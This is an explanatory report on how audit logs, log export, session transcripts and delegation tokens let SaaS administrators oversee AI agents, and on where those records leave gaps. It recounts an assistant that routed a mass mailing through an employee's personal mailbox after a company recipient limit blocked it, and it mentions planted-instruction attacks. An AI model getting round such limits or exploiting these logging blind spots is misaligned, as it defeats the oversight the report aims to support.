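# Audit Logs, Log Export and API Access as Controls over AI Agents in SaaS Platforms

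## How AI agents act inside SaaS platforms, and what an audit log is

Software as a service (SaaS) is business software that a vendor hosts and customers use over the internet, such as a document workspace, a code host or a customer database. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software by calling tools, with or without a person approving each step. On a SaaS platform, an agent can do much of what an employee can, such as reading a page, rewriting it, sending it outside the company or deleting it.

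Administrators have three main tools for overseeing AI agents in a SaaS platform. The audit log is the platform's central, time-ordered record of who did what to which object. Log export copies that record to systems the customer controls. The third tool is restricting the API (application programming interface), through which programs read and change data on the platform. These restrictions determine which agents can act and on what.

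Audit logs are much older than AI agents. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, covering both access to a system and the operations performed on it. Each entry is an event, and its actor is the person, agent or program listed as having performed the action. The document workspace Notion is a fairly typical case. Notion's *Audit log* lists more than a hundred types of event, from an edited page to a changed password, and shows who acted and when, with an IP address where one is available. The log comes only with the Enterprise Plan and starts recording at the upgrade, so a company that upgrades because of an incident won't find that incident in the log.

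### Three routes to the platform

Some agents are built into the platform. GitHub has Copilot, Notion has Custom Agents, and The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) lists Claude inside Salesforce and Slack, and Copilot inside Microsoft 365. These agents use the application's own features as tools and get their permissions from its permission model. Customers can limit them to some extent. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* says that only workspace owners can create Custom Agents by default, and that a page's owner can remove an agent from it. But a built-in agent sends nothing through the customer's network. Many companies route AI traffic through a gateway that inspects outgoing requests, and that gateway has nothing to inspect when an agent inside Salesforce reads customer records and writes comments on them. *Radio With No Radar* makes this point while arguing for security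 products that work inside the platform, but the point doesn't depend on that argument. To find out what a built-in agent did, the customer has to rely on what the vendor chooses to record.

An outside agent runs on another company's servers or an employee's laptop and connects to the platform over the internet. It needs a token, a credential that lets a program use an API without a password. It usually gets one through OAuth, the standard by which a user or administrator grants a token to an outside application. Each token has a scope, the set of actions and data it permits, such as reading files but not changing them. Many outside agents now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its documentation describes as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for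 the custom connection that every new data source had needed. MCP spread quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The customer can also write its own program that contains a language model and give it an API key or a service account. An API key is a secret string that the platform accepts in place of a login, and a service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Companies have used both for decades to run scripts. A script repeats the same few operations, while an agent chooses its operations as it runs, so the account name reveals much less about what the account will do. Surapani and colleagues point out that the platform can check only whether the caller has the static key,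 so it cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who copied the key. They also describe "shadow agents", which employees set up with shared keys or their own access grants and never register. The platform may have only a generic key to identify these agents by.

These routes can overlap. MCP makes authorization optional, and under its specification, programs that communicate with an MCP server over a local channel should take credentials from their environment instead of using OAuth. A coding assistant on a laptop may therefore use MCP and still hold an ordinary API key. An administrator can usually learn more from the credential an agent holds than from the route it uses.

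### One edit, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an outside agent to change the launch date on a project page. The employee is the delegator, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent's software sends the request to a language model with descriptions of the available tools, and the model returns a structured call with the name of an editing tool, the page and the new text. Before anything happens on the platform, the agent's software can store the request and the proposed call, show the call to the employee and wait for approval. The model might also decline, but Surapani and colleagues argue that its choice should not count as an authorization decision, so another component has to decide whether to allow the action.

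An agent that has never connected before has no token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that governs access over the web, describes how it gets one. When the agent's software sends a request, the MCP server in front of the platform's data rejects it with status code 401, "unauthorized". The reply points to information about the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and should also list the scopes that the request needs. The agent's software then opens a browser window in which the employee can approve or refuse the connection. If the employee approves, the authorization server sends back a code, which the software exchanges for a token. Administrators can also block connections in advance. Notion, for example, lets workspace owners keep an allowlist of outside AI tools. It also logs an event when someone connects such a tool.

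The software now repeats its request with the token attached, and it must attach the token to every later request too. Each time, the server must check that the token is still valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server. If the token is expired or invalid, the server returns another 401. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should return a 403 ("forbidden") and list the missing scopes. The specification recommends that an agent acting for a user then request a token with wider scopes, so a 403 can lead to a new consent screen where an employee clicks "allow".

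Besides checking the scope, the platform checks whether its own permissions let this account edit this page. If they do, the platform changes the date and writes an event to the audit log, which in Notion has the type "Page edited". It then returns the result to the agent, whose software can store that too. Once the date has changed, the action can be undone but no longer refused. Refusals at earlier steps may not appear in the audit log. The page events that Notion lists describe completed actions such as edits, moves and deletions, and none of them records an edit that the platform refused.

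The other two routes shorten this sequence. A customer's own program usually already has its key, so no consent screen appears and the first check is on the key. With a built-in agent, the whole exchange happens inside the vendor's systems, and the customer can influence it only through settings and page permissions.

None of these checks establishes that the edit was what the employee wanted. According to security guidance from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a thief with a stolen token can send requests that appear legitimate to the server. Even when the request comes from the right agent, a scope such as "read files" doesn't specify the task, the documents it concerns or when it ends. Surapani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a division of roles. In the example, the employee asked for the edit, the model chose it, the agent's software held the token, and the platform carried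 out the edit. The platform writes the audit log using only the information that arrived with the request.

### Audit log, transcript and telemetry

Information missing from the audit log may exist in two other records of an agent's work, the transcript and the telemetry. A transcript stores the prompts, responses and tool calls of an agent session. Telemetry is the technical data that the agent's own software emits while it runs, such as how long each tool call took and which calls failed. Who holds these records depends on the route the agent uses.

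| Record | Built-in agent | Outside agent | Customer's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Platform vendor | Platform vendor | Platform vendor |
| Transcript | Platform vendor | Whoever runs the agent, often a second vendor | Customer, if the program saves it |
| Telemetry | Platform vendor | Whoever runs the agent | Customer, if the program emits it |

An investigator uses the audit log to find which object changed, when, and under whose name, and the transcript to find what the employee asked for and what the agent had read before it acted. An engineer uses telemetry to check whether the software worked, for instance whether an agent sent the same edit four times because the first three replies never arrived.

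Even when one vendor holds all the records, it may keep them in different places and for different periods. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* directs administrators to a list of agent sessions from the last 24 hours and to the audit log for agent activity from the last 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a session identifier that links an event to its session.

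A case in the same Hacker News article shows why a company may need more than one record of what an agent did. An employee asked an AI assistant to start a mass mailing, but the company's automation hit a limit on recipients and failed. The assistant also had access to the employee's personal mailbox and offered to send the batch from there. The employee agreed without noticing what that meant, and an unknown number of outsiders got mail from a private account. The audit log of the company's mailing platform could show the failed attempt at most, because the messages left through a mailbox the company does not administer. The transcript, if one was kept, would contain the assistant's offer and the employee's approval.

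Companies that want to compare records from several platforms usually collect them in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which searches logs from many sources and raises alerts. Notion can send workspace events to a SIEM as they occur. The events include metadata (who did what, when and from where) but not page content, so an analyst would see that the agent edited the project page but not that it changed the launch date.

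### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A security control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, as defined in *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), ISO/IEC's international catalogue of controls, known as ISO/IEC 27002. The catalogue labels each of its 93 controls as preventive, detective or corrective, or as more than one of these. According to ISO27001security, a reference site on these standards, the label depends on the stage of an incident at which the control acts.

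A preventive control stops an action before it happens. For example, a workspace owner can use Notion's allowlist to keep out unapproved AI tools. The remedy in the mass-mailing case was also preventive, since it was a rule that blocks any attempt to reach more than fifty external domains. API restrictions are preventive controls too.

Detective controls reveal an action while it is happening or afterward. For example, a SIEM rule can alert the security team when an agent edits an unusual number of pages within an hour. The audit log and its export belong in this group, but only if a person or software monitors the log. FedVTE, a US government training program in cybersecurity, gives "log monitoring" as its example of a detective control. Export lets software do the monitoring and can make events available sooner. Notion warns that events may take some time to appear in its own log view and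 recommends the SIEM stream to anyone who needs them in real time.

A corrective control limits or repairs damage. If an agent moves a page to the trash, a user can restore it, though by default Notion empties the trash after 30 days. An administrator can also switch off the agent. Notion (2026) suggests this for agents that use up their budget too quickly, but it also works for an agent that is editing the wrong pages. Revoking a token limits the damage by preventing further edits, so it is both corrective and preventive, but it does not undo earlier edits.

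Correction often relies on detection, because someone has to know which page to restore. Some agent actions can't be corrected at all. Once an agent has emailed a customer list to someone, no setting can undo the disclosure. An audit log is no substitute for a control that blocks such actions. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells federal managers to prioritize preventive controls.

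### Two meanings of "API access"

Vendors and administrators use "API access" to mean two things. It can mean access to the API through which agents act, where a token lets a program read or change pages. It can also mean access to an API for fetching the audit log, where a token lets a program only read events. A price list that includes "API access" may offer only one of them. Customers don't always have to fetch the log themselves. Notion's SIEM stream uses a webhook, which means the platform sends each event to a web address the customer has registered.

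Confusing log export with API access leads to practical mistakes. A program that fetches logs is an API client with a token, so an administrator who blocks all unapproved programs to keep agents out may also cut off the company's own log collection. An administrator might also give an agent a token meant for log collection, which would let it read a record of everyone's activity in the company. API activity also does not necessarily reach the exported log. Notion offers Enterprise customers admin APIs for automating administrative work, but it classes most activity on them as organization events, which remain in Notion's own audit log and never go to the customer's SIEM.

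## What the log records when an agent acts

Every vendor describes its audit log in its own vocabulary, so comparing them requires a common list of what a log could contain. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) supply one in the Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The third of ten principles in its companion report on AI agents is auditability, which means that authorized people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterward. To allow this, the report recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, tool invocations, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces.

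Suppose again that an employee asks an outside agent to change the launch date on a project page. The inputs are the employee's request and any pages the agent reads. The tool invocation is the call to the editing tool, and its parameters are the page and the new text. The output is the tool's reply, and the outcome is the new date on the page. A reasoning trace is the text in which the model works out what to do. Bengio and colleagues want it to cover how the agent divided the task, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions.

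This standard is hard for a SaaS platform to meet. An outside agent doesn't send the platform the employee's request or the model's reasoning, so the platform can't log them. A vendor that builds its own agent can log much more. Microsoft has an agent that runs commands in its Azure cloud, and that agent's log comes fairly close to the full list. It records the start and end of every tool call, with the tool's name, arguments and result, and each time a person approves or rejects a proposed action.

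### Which actions produce an event

The best place to find out what a log records is the list of event types in the vendor's documentation, and the wording of each entry matters. Notion specifies whether a user, an integration (a program connected through Notion's API) or an external AI tool can cause each event. All three can cause "Page created", "Page edited" and "Page moved". "Page viewed" covers a user viewing a page and an integration or external AI tool reading its data. Other events record when an external AI tool connects to the workspace ("MCP server connected"), searches it ("Content search queried") or reads comments ("Comments read"). The events for reading are valuable because an agent can leak a page without changing it.

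Other entries don't mention external AI tools. In Notion's descriptions, a user or an integration can move a page to the trash, but only a user can export a page, download a file or add a comment. External AI tools may be unable to do these things, Notion may log their actions in some other way, or the descriptions may be out of date. The entries on comments look incomplete, since they list integrations as able to edit and delete comments but not to add them. An administrator can find out by having an agent try the action and checking the log.

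Notion logs the start of each run of its built-in Custom Agents and whether the run completed or failed. When an agent creates, edits or deletes a page, Notion logs a normal page event with the agent as the actor and the person who triggered the run in the metadata. Notion also says that the log does not include what an agent did during a specific run, which probably means that it omits the agent's steps between page changes.

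Event names can also mislead. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's assistant for large organizations, records events in its Activity Feed. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, a "viewed" event means that a Claude app loaded some content, perhaps in the background, not that a person looked at it. The apps can also display a saved copy without producing any event. Event counts can be unreliable for another reason. Microsoft warns that one action in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, can trigger several events, and moving a page in Notion may produce both a move event and a permission event. A SIEM rule that counts events as if they were actions will therefore raise false alarms.

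Claude Enterprise also has an older audit log, which administrators export as a file. It belongs to the company that runs the agent, not to the platform where the agent acts. Of the 35 event types Anthropic lists for it, 25 concern sign-ins, accounts, invitations and the organization as a whole, and ten concern projects, files and conversations. None is a tool call. If Claude were the agent that changed the launch date, this log might show that the employee started a conversation, but it would contain nothing about the project page.

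### What the fields contain

An event's fields determine how much an investigator can learn from it. GitHub describes four key fields for agents. The `action` field records what the agent did, such as `pull_request.create` for proposing a change to some code. The `actor_is_agent` field is always true for an agent's events. The `user` field identifies the person who initiated the event, and `agent_session_id` identifies the agent session, if the event resulted from one, and is otherwise absent. None of these fields contains the prompt. On a code host, the changed text is usually easy to find because the repository keeps its own history.

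Microsoft's record for Copilot, its built-in assistant, is the most detailed of the four. It is part of the audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. According to Microsoft's documentation, the `AccessedResources` field lists every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed to respond. Each entry includes an identifier, any sensitivity label the company applied, and the kind of access, such as read, create or modify. The record also identifies the agent and its version, the AI model and the plugins involved. For example, the plugin value `BingWebSearch` shows that Copilot used the public web.

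The same field also covers failures, with a status for each item and details of any policy that blocked or restricted access. Notion's page events describe only completed actions, so an agent's repeated failed attempts to open confidential files are easier to notice in Purview. Another value shows whether Microsoft detected a cross-prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a document it will read. But the record doesn't include the document's text, and a "modify" entry doesn't specify what changed.

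An investigator can miss these records by searching for the wrong type. `CopilotInteraction` is for Copilot applications that Microsoft developed. `ConnectedAIAppInteraction` is for custom-built Copilots and third-party applications that the customer has deployed and registered, and `AIAppInteraction` is for third-party applications that the customer hasn't deployed and registered. Yet in an example on the same page, Microsoft puts a custom-built agent from Copilot Studio under `CopilotInteraction`, so a careful search includes both `CopilotInteraction` and `ConnectedAIAppInteraction`. `AIAppInteraction` records exist only if the customer has turned on pay-as-you-go billing for them.

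Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema*, the reference list of record types and fields, has a separate type, `OutlookCopilotAutomation`, for automated work in Outlook without an explicit user interaction. A search only for interactions would miss an agent that works through a mailbox overnight. An outside agent that opens a file through Microsoft's API may leave no Copilot record. The log then contains an ordinary file event, with an optional field for the name of the application that acted on the user's behalf.

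The Claude Enterprise log has nine columns: the time, the actor, the event, details of the event, the object affected, and four that describe the connection and device. Anthropic warns that the export contains identifiers for chats and projects but not their titles or content. The documentation isn't fully consistent about titles, because the event for renaming a conversation has a field for the new name. A company that treats chat titles as confidential can rename a test chat to check whether the new title appears in the export.

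Fields can also lose their values over time. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has omitted file names and titles from the file, project document and artifact events in its Activity Feed, including events from before that date. An investigator can look up a name using the object's identifier until someone deletes the object. If an agent uploads a file and then deletes it, the feed may identify the file only by an identifier that can no longer be used to find its name.

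### Where vendors keep prompts and responses

GitHub, Microsoft and Anthropic store the text of agent sessions outside their audit logs. In its guide to reviewing the log, GitHub explains that the log covers agent activity on the GitHub website but not session data, such as prompts, from a user's own machine. Customers who want that data need a custom solution, such as scripts that send events from Copilot's command-line tool to their own logging service.

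GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers whose employees use company-managed accounts now have a simpler option. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July a stream of prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients, including cloud agents, the command-line tool and code editors. An administrator has to turn it on and can send it to a SIEM or fetch the last 48 hours of data on demand. The administrator sets up the stream in the audit log settings, but its records have a different structure from audit events.

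Each record in the stream contains either a request or a response. GitHub trims the text to keep a record within 1 MB and marks a trimmed record with a `truncated` field; if the field is missing, the text is complete. The nine documented fields include a user, a time and a request identifier, but not the `agent_session_id` that appears in the audit log. Unless the text contains the session ID, an analyst who wants the prompt behind a pull request has to match the stream record to the audit log entry by user and time. This is harder if the same person had several agents running at once.

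According to Microsoft, the audit log for Copilot Studio contains an identifier for the transcript but not the full text, which compliance staff can view in a separate tool, Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) describes the same gap in the audit data that reaches Microsoft's security products. An analyst there can see the time, user, application and type of action, but has to switch to DSPM for AI to read the prompt. For Agent 365, its service for managing agents, Microsoft writes that the audit log "captures" prompts and responses. This probably means that the log notes that a prompt occurred, since the `Messages` field in Copilot's audit records has an identifier for each prompt and response but no place for their text.

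Microsoft records the arguments of tool calls and the tools' responses in yet another place, the telemetry that Copilot Studio emits, and shortens them when they are large. This telemetry covers only sessions in which the user has signed in, and it leaves out any agent whose name is longer than 42 characters.

Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organization retrieve records about its use of Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that the Activity Feed records who did what and when, without prompts or responses. Retrieving transcripts takes separate requests and a more powerful key. Transcripts are available for many kinds of Claude Enterprise session and include the user's prompts, Claude's responses, and tool calls with their results. Anthropic cuts each tool input and each text entry in a result to 10,000 bytes by default, or to about 1 MiB if the customer asks for more. The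 transcripts omit images and the model's reasoning. If a company runs its own program on the Claude API with an API key, the Compliance API returns none of that program's message content, so the program has to save its own transcripts.

The table compares the four audit logs with the list in the Singapore Consensus. The last row shows where to look for the text each log lacks.

| What to capture | Notion | GitHub (key agent fields) | Microsoft Purview (Copilot record) | Anthropic's Claude Enterprise |
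|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pages the agent read, but no prompt | None | Items Copilot read, and an identifier for the prompt | Identifier of the conversation |
| Tool invocations | Only the resulting page action or search | Only the resulting action | Plugins, and the kind of access to each item | None |
| Parameters | The page, not the new text | None | The item, not the new text | None |
| Outputs | None | None | Identifier of the response | None |
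| Outcomes | Completed actions; whether a Custom Agent run completed or failed | Completed actions | Success or failure for each item | None for actions on other platforms |
| Reasoning traces | None | None | None | None |
| Where the text is | With whoever runs the agent | Session stream, in preview | DSPM for AI | Transcripts in the Compliance API |

Reasoning traces are missing from all four logs and from Anthropic's transcripts. An investigator who wants to know why an agent chose one page over another usually has to infer the reason from what the agent read and did. A customer can get the other items by combining the log with the transcript, if the vendor offers transcripts for that kind of session and the customer has turned them on.

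### Settings changes and sign-ins

A log can have hundreds of event types for AI and still contain very little about what agents do. For example, GitHub says that searching its audit log for `action:copilot` returns events about the company's Copilot plan, such as an administrator giving someone a license, while `actor:Copilot` returns the agent's own activity. An administrator who runs only the first search might conclude that the agent has done nothing.

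Sign-in events have a similar limit. An employee may connect an outside agent to a workspace once, and the agent can then use its token for thousands of reads and edits. The connection event shows that the agent had access from that day on, but not whether it used that access or for what.

Settings events still help establish what an agent could do at a given time. Notion logs changes to a Custom Agent's instructions, model, connections, web access and the pages it can reach. If an agent published confidential figures on Tuesday and someone had given it web access on Monday, the log records who made that change. Microsoft records both the old and new values when a setting that applies to the whole organization changes. None of the four logs records both the old and new text of a page that an agent edits.

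In October and November 2025, Microsoft added separate events for administering Copilot agents, including publishing, blocking, deploying and removing them (Microsoft, 2025). Tobias Asböck, a systems engineer, tested these events for Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). He found events for agents made in Copilot Studio but none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents, third-party agents or SharePoint agents, even when an administrator had blocked a prebuilt or SharePoint agent. He also couldn't trace the history of an agent that had been deployed by mistake. Microsoft's field list includes values for its own agents and for external ones, but a documented value doesn't prove that the log contains such events. The test dates from early 2026, and Microsoft may have closed the gap since then.

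### What metadata and content can prove

These logs contain mostly metadata. Companies often have to choose how much of the content (the text of the prompt, the page and the response) to collect, and the launch date example shows why that choice matters.

Suppose the employee's colleagues notice on Wednesday that the date on the project page is wrong. In Notion's audit log, they find that the outside agent's connection searched the workspace on Tuesday at 14:02, read three pages, and then edited the project page at 14:03. Notion also records a page's audience with page events, so the colleagues can tell that the page was public on the web and that outsiders could see the edit.

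They can't prove that the agent changed the date. The event would look the same if the agent had corrected a spelling mistake, and a person who edited the page at 14:10 might have introduced the wrong date. If the date were a database property rather than part of the page's text, the event would be "Page property edited", which is only slightly more specific. To find out what changed, they need an earlier version of the page or a record of the text that the agent sent.

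The cause is even less certain. The employee may have typed the wrong date, or the agent may have misunderstood the request. One of the three pages may have contained an old schedule that the agent copied, or an instruction that someone had planted. Each of these would leave the same events in the log. The metadata does narrow the search to three pages, which someone can read.

If the agent was Claude and its session is available through the Compliance API, the colleagues can probably settle the question from the transcript, which contains the employee's request, the text Claude read from the three pages and the new text it sent to the editing tool. They should ask for the longer version because a planted instruction near the end of a long page could lie beyond the default limit of 10,000 bytes.

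Anthropic cautions that for sessions on a user's machine, a transcript shows what Claude was asked to do and what it returned, not what happened on the device. The same caution applies to work on another company's platform, because a tool may report success when an edit failed, or the connection may break before the reply arrives. The event in the platform's own log is better evidence that the edit took place.

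The main argument against collecting content is how much it can reveal. GitHub lets companies collect telemetry from Copilot through OpenTelemetry, an open standard, and warns that content capture can include source code, file contents, prompts, commands and tool results. Every category is off by default. A company can turn on only the identity category, which adds the user's account name and the machine's name without collecting any prompts. GitHub suggests adding other categories when an audit or investigation requires them. That keeps sensitive text out of the logs, but turning on content capture later won't recover earlier prompts. For agents that can edit important records or send data outside the company, it makes more sense to collect content from the start and restrict who can read it.

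Purview's Copilot record contains no prompts or document text, but it includes the results of Microsoft's checks on that text, such as whether a prompt was an attempt to get around the AI's safety rules or whether a file contained planted instructions. A SIEM can raise an alert from such a result without storing anything confidential, but someone still has to read the text to find out whether the alert is right.

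## Telling the agent's actions from the person's

A platform usually takes the actor's name from the credential sent with a request. If an outside agent uses an employee's own token, the platform may log the agent's edits under the employee's name. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) calls this impersonation. Within the token's limits, the agent has the employee's rights and is indistinguishable from the employee. Some platforms also mark the connection, as Notion does for external AI tools. Without such a mark, the event looks the same whether the employee or an agent changed the launch date.

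Employees also give agents their passwords, or run agents on a laptop under their own account. According to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, both practices are common and weaken non-repudiation, the assurance that a person can't credibly deny an action. A company might blame an employee for an agent's mistake, and an employee who deleted a file on purpose can blame the agent.

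When several programs share a service account, the log shows that a program acted but records all of them under the same name. If a sales agent, a support agent and a nightly script use one account and a customer record is deleted at 02:10, any of the three could have deleted it. The actor field also doesn't show which employee, if any, asked for the deletion.

An investigator has to find out which agent acted, who authorized the action and who is responsible for the agent, and these can be three different parties. For example, a salesperson asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records, and it deletes 400 that aren't duplicates. The agent acted, the salesperson authorized only the removal of duplicates, and the manager who put the agent into service may be responsible for it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry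 coalitions asked NIST for a similar separation, with records that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent carried out.

### Datadog's user, delegator and mode fields

Datadog, a service for monitoring software and servers, records an agent and the person it acts for in separate fields. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes how this works for the company's own agents, such as Bits Chat. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, its details go in the `@usr` fields, where an administrator would expect the person's, and the person's details go in the `@delegator` fields. The `@evt.actor.mode` field is `interactive` if a user was present and approved the action, and `autonomous` if a system trigger started it with no user involved.

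| Field | Employee acts directly | Agent acts for the employee | Agent acts on a system trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@usr` | Employee | Agent | Agent |
| `@delegator` | Absent | Employee | Absent |
| `@evt.actor.mode` | Absent | `interactive` | `autonomous` |

Suppose the employee with ID 4821 changes one dashboard and asks Bits Chat to change three more. An administrator who wants to see all of this employee's activity might search for `@usr.id:4821`. That returns only one event, because the other three have the agent's ID in the user field. The corrected query returns all four:

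`(@usr.id:4821 OR @delegator.id:4821)`

Datadog recommends searching by ID because the name fields contain full names, not email addresses. An administrator can find agent activity across the whole company by searching for `@evt.actor.mode:*`, which returns every event that has a mode.

SIEM rules written before the company had agents can go wrong in the same way. A rule that counts deletions by `@usr.id` won't count the deletions an employee delegated to an agent toward that employee's total. It may also add up the deletions one agent made for twenty people and raise a false alert.

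Even the corrected query can miss delegated actions, because Datadog is adding these fields one agent and one type of action at a time. Its coverage table shows how far it has got:

| Agent | Status | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bits SRE | Tracked | Mode and delegator for most actions, but not for some tool calls and investigation steps |
| Bits Chat | Partially tracked | Both fields for requests from the full chat page, neither for requests from the inline chat panel |
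| Bits Security Analyst | Tracked | `autonomous` mode, with no delegator because no person is involved |
| Bits Agent Builder | Not yet tracked | Neither field |
| Actions through Datadog's MCP server | Tracked | A separate field, `is_mcp_call` |
| Third-party or customer-built agents | Not tracked | Nothing that separates them from ordinary use of keys and tokens |

A missing mode field doesn't prove that a person acted directly. With Bits Chat, for example, an employee can ask the same agent for the same change in two places, but the log records a delegator only when the request is made in one of them.

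The last two rows overlap. If an outside agent connects through Datadog's MCP server, a search for `is_mcp_call:true` will find its actions, and each event links to others from the same session. If the same agent uses an API key, its events look like those of any script. A company can reduce this problem by giving each agent it builds a separate service account with a recognizable name. Datadog still won't label the account as an agent, but administrators will recognize it from the name.

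Dust, a platform for building company agents, does the opposite. According to Dust's *Audit Logs*, the actor in a `tool.executed` event is the user or API key that initiated the action, and the `metadata.actor_type` field shows whether AI carried it out. Searching for an employee on Dust therefore returns both the employee's own actions and the agent's, while searching the user field on Datadog leaves out the agent's. A company that sends both logs to a SIEM should first map them to the same two fields, one for the agent and one for whoever delegated the action.

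### Tokens that carry both names

Datadog can fill in both names for its own agents because it runs them. With an outside agent, both names have to arrive with the request, and RFC 8693 provides a standard way to send them. It works with various kinds of token, but defines its new fields for the JSON Web Token (JWT), a block of data, usually signed, that contains named statements called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, the person or program the token is about. The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the party the subject has delegated rights to.

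To get a token with both claims, the agent sends the authorization server a `subject_token`, which represents the employee, and an `actor_token`, which represents the agent. The server validates both and applies its own policy. It can also check the employee's token for a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for the employee. The server can then issue a token with the employee in `sub` and the agent in `act`. The standard leaves this decision to the server, so sending both tokens doesn't guarantee a result that names both parties. If the agent sends only the `subject_token`, delegation is impossible and the agent impersonates the employee.

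These claims put the person in the main position and the agent in the additional one, the reverse of Datadog's fields. If a platform copies `sub` into its user field and ignores `act`, its log will name only the employee, even though the request included the agent's name.

### A person and two agents

The `act` claim can also describe a chain of delegation. In a longer version of the launch date example, the employee asks a planning agent to update a project schedule, and the planning agent passes the page edit to an editing agent.

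1. The employee signs in, and the planning agent receives a token with the employee in `sub`.
2. The planning agent exchanges this token, presenting its own `actor_token` as well. The new token has the employee in `sub` and the planning agent in `act`. The planning agent sends it to the editing agent.
3. The editing agent exchanges that token in the same way. The authorization server puts the editing agent in `act` and nests the planning agent inside it. The editing agent sends the result to the document platform.

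Leaving out expiry times and other details, the final token contains:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "editing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. Under RFC 8693, a platform must base its access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information. The planning agent's name can therefore help an investigator, but the platform isn't supposed to use it to refuse the edit.

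The chain is only as complete as the last exchange leaves it:

| What happens at the last exchange | Names the platform receives | What the log would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The server keeps the whole chain | Employee, editing agent, planning agent | The planning agent passed the employee's task to the editing agent |
| The server adds the editing agent but drops the earlier `act` | Employee, editing agent | The employee went directly to the editing agent |
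| The editing agent sends no `actor_token`, and the server issues a token without `act` | Employee | The employee edited the page personally |

A missing name for the planning agent may be the hardest loss to notice, because the log still looks complete. An investigator would open the editing agent's transcript, find an instruction to change the date and assume the employee had written it. If the planning agent had misread the request, the investigator would blame the employee for the mistake.

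RFC 8693 doesn't prevent this because it allows nested actors but doesn't define interoperable rules for preserving or validating the chain across several exchanges (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). Their internet draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes six formats that differ in how much of the chain they disclose. An internet draft is a working document that can change or lapse, and the current version expires on December 17, 2026.

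Exchanging tokens also makes it harder to stop an agent. An exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, so if an administrator revokes the employee's original token, the editing agent's token may keep working until it expires, depending on the product.

Auth0, an identity service, already issues tokens with an `act` claim for agents in an early-access feature. In the example in Auth0's *Agent Identity in Tokens*, the nested actor is the browser app where the user signed in, so an investigator can't assume that every actor in the chain is an agent. The `sub_profile` claim gives each party's type, such as `user`, `ai_agent` or `browser_app`. Auth0 took this claim from another internet draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), and customers have to turn it on for each API. Auth0 limits a chain to four nested `act` levels. It also supports these token exchanges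 only when the subject is a user, so an agent that starts work on a timer can't begin one.

### Separate identities in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra manages sign-ins and permissions for Microsoft's services and other applications. Its Agent ID system gives each agent its own identity, created from a template called a blueprint. In a token, the `azp` claim (`appid` in older tokens) identifies the agent, and the `oid` claim identifies the subject. Numeric codes in two other claims show whether the actor and the subject are agents.

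| How the agent works | Subject in `oid` | Type of subject (`idtyp`) | Code for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a person | The person | `user` | No agent code |
| On its own | The agent | `app` | 11 |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | `user` | 13 |

A platform that reads only `oid` and `idtyp` will log the agent's user account as an ordinary user, because its type is `user`, just like an employee's. Microsoft's documented claims identify the current agent and its parent application, but not an earlier agent in a chain. Microsoft recommends that platforms log the parent application but not use it to decide on access.

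Entra's own audit log records changes such as the creation of an account. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how well the log distinguishes agents. It describes an `agentType` property that is `notAgentic` for ordinary users and applications and has other values for agents. But according to the Agent ID FAQ, agents appear by default as users or service principals (Entra's term for an application's identity), and an administrator has to look up the object ID to tell which are agents. The FAQ may be older than the property. When a company fetches the log through the API, Microsoft returns the `agentType` value for an agent's user account only if the request includes the header `Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members`.

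The log of calls to Microsoft Graph, the API for much of Microsoft 365, is less helpful because, according to Microsoft, it doesn't separate agents from other identities. An agent appears as an application, and its user account as a user. To identify agents, an analyst has to combine these records with Entra's sign-in logs. Agents may be spread across four types of sign-in log, but the sign-in view has an "Is Agent" filter.

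Ping Identity, another vendor, lets administrators filter an audit report by a particular agent's identity. Ping Identity's *AI agent logging and auditing* notes that agents share their event types with applications, so a search for "Application Created" can return events for both. An investigator still needs the SaaS platform's own log to find out which page an agent edited.

### Choosing a credential

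The table compares the four ways to connect an agent. It assumes that the platform logs every name it receives.

| Credential | What the log can prove | What it costs to run | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own token | Someone or something with the employee's access acted | Almost nothing | The agent's actions look like the employee's |
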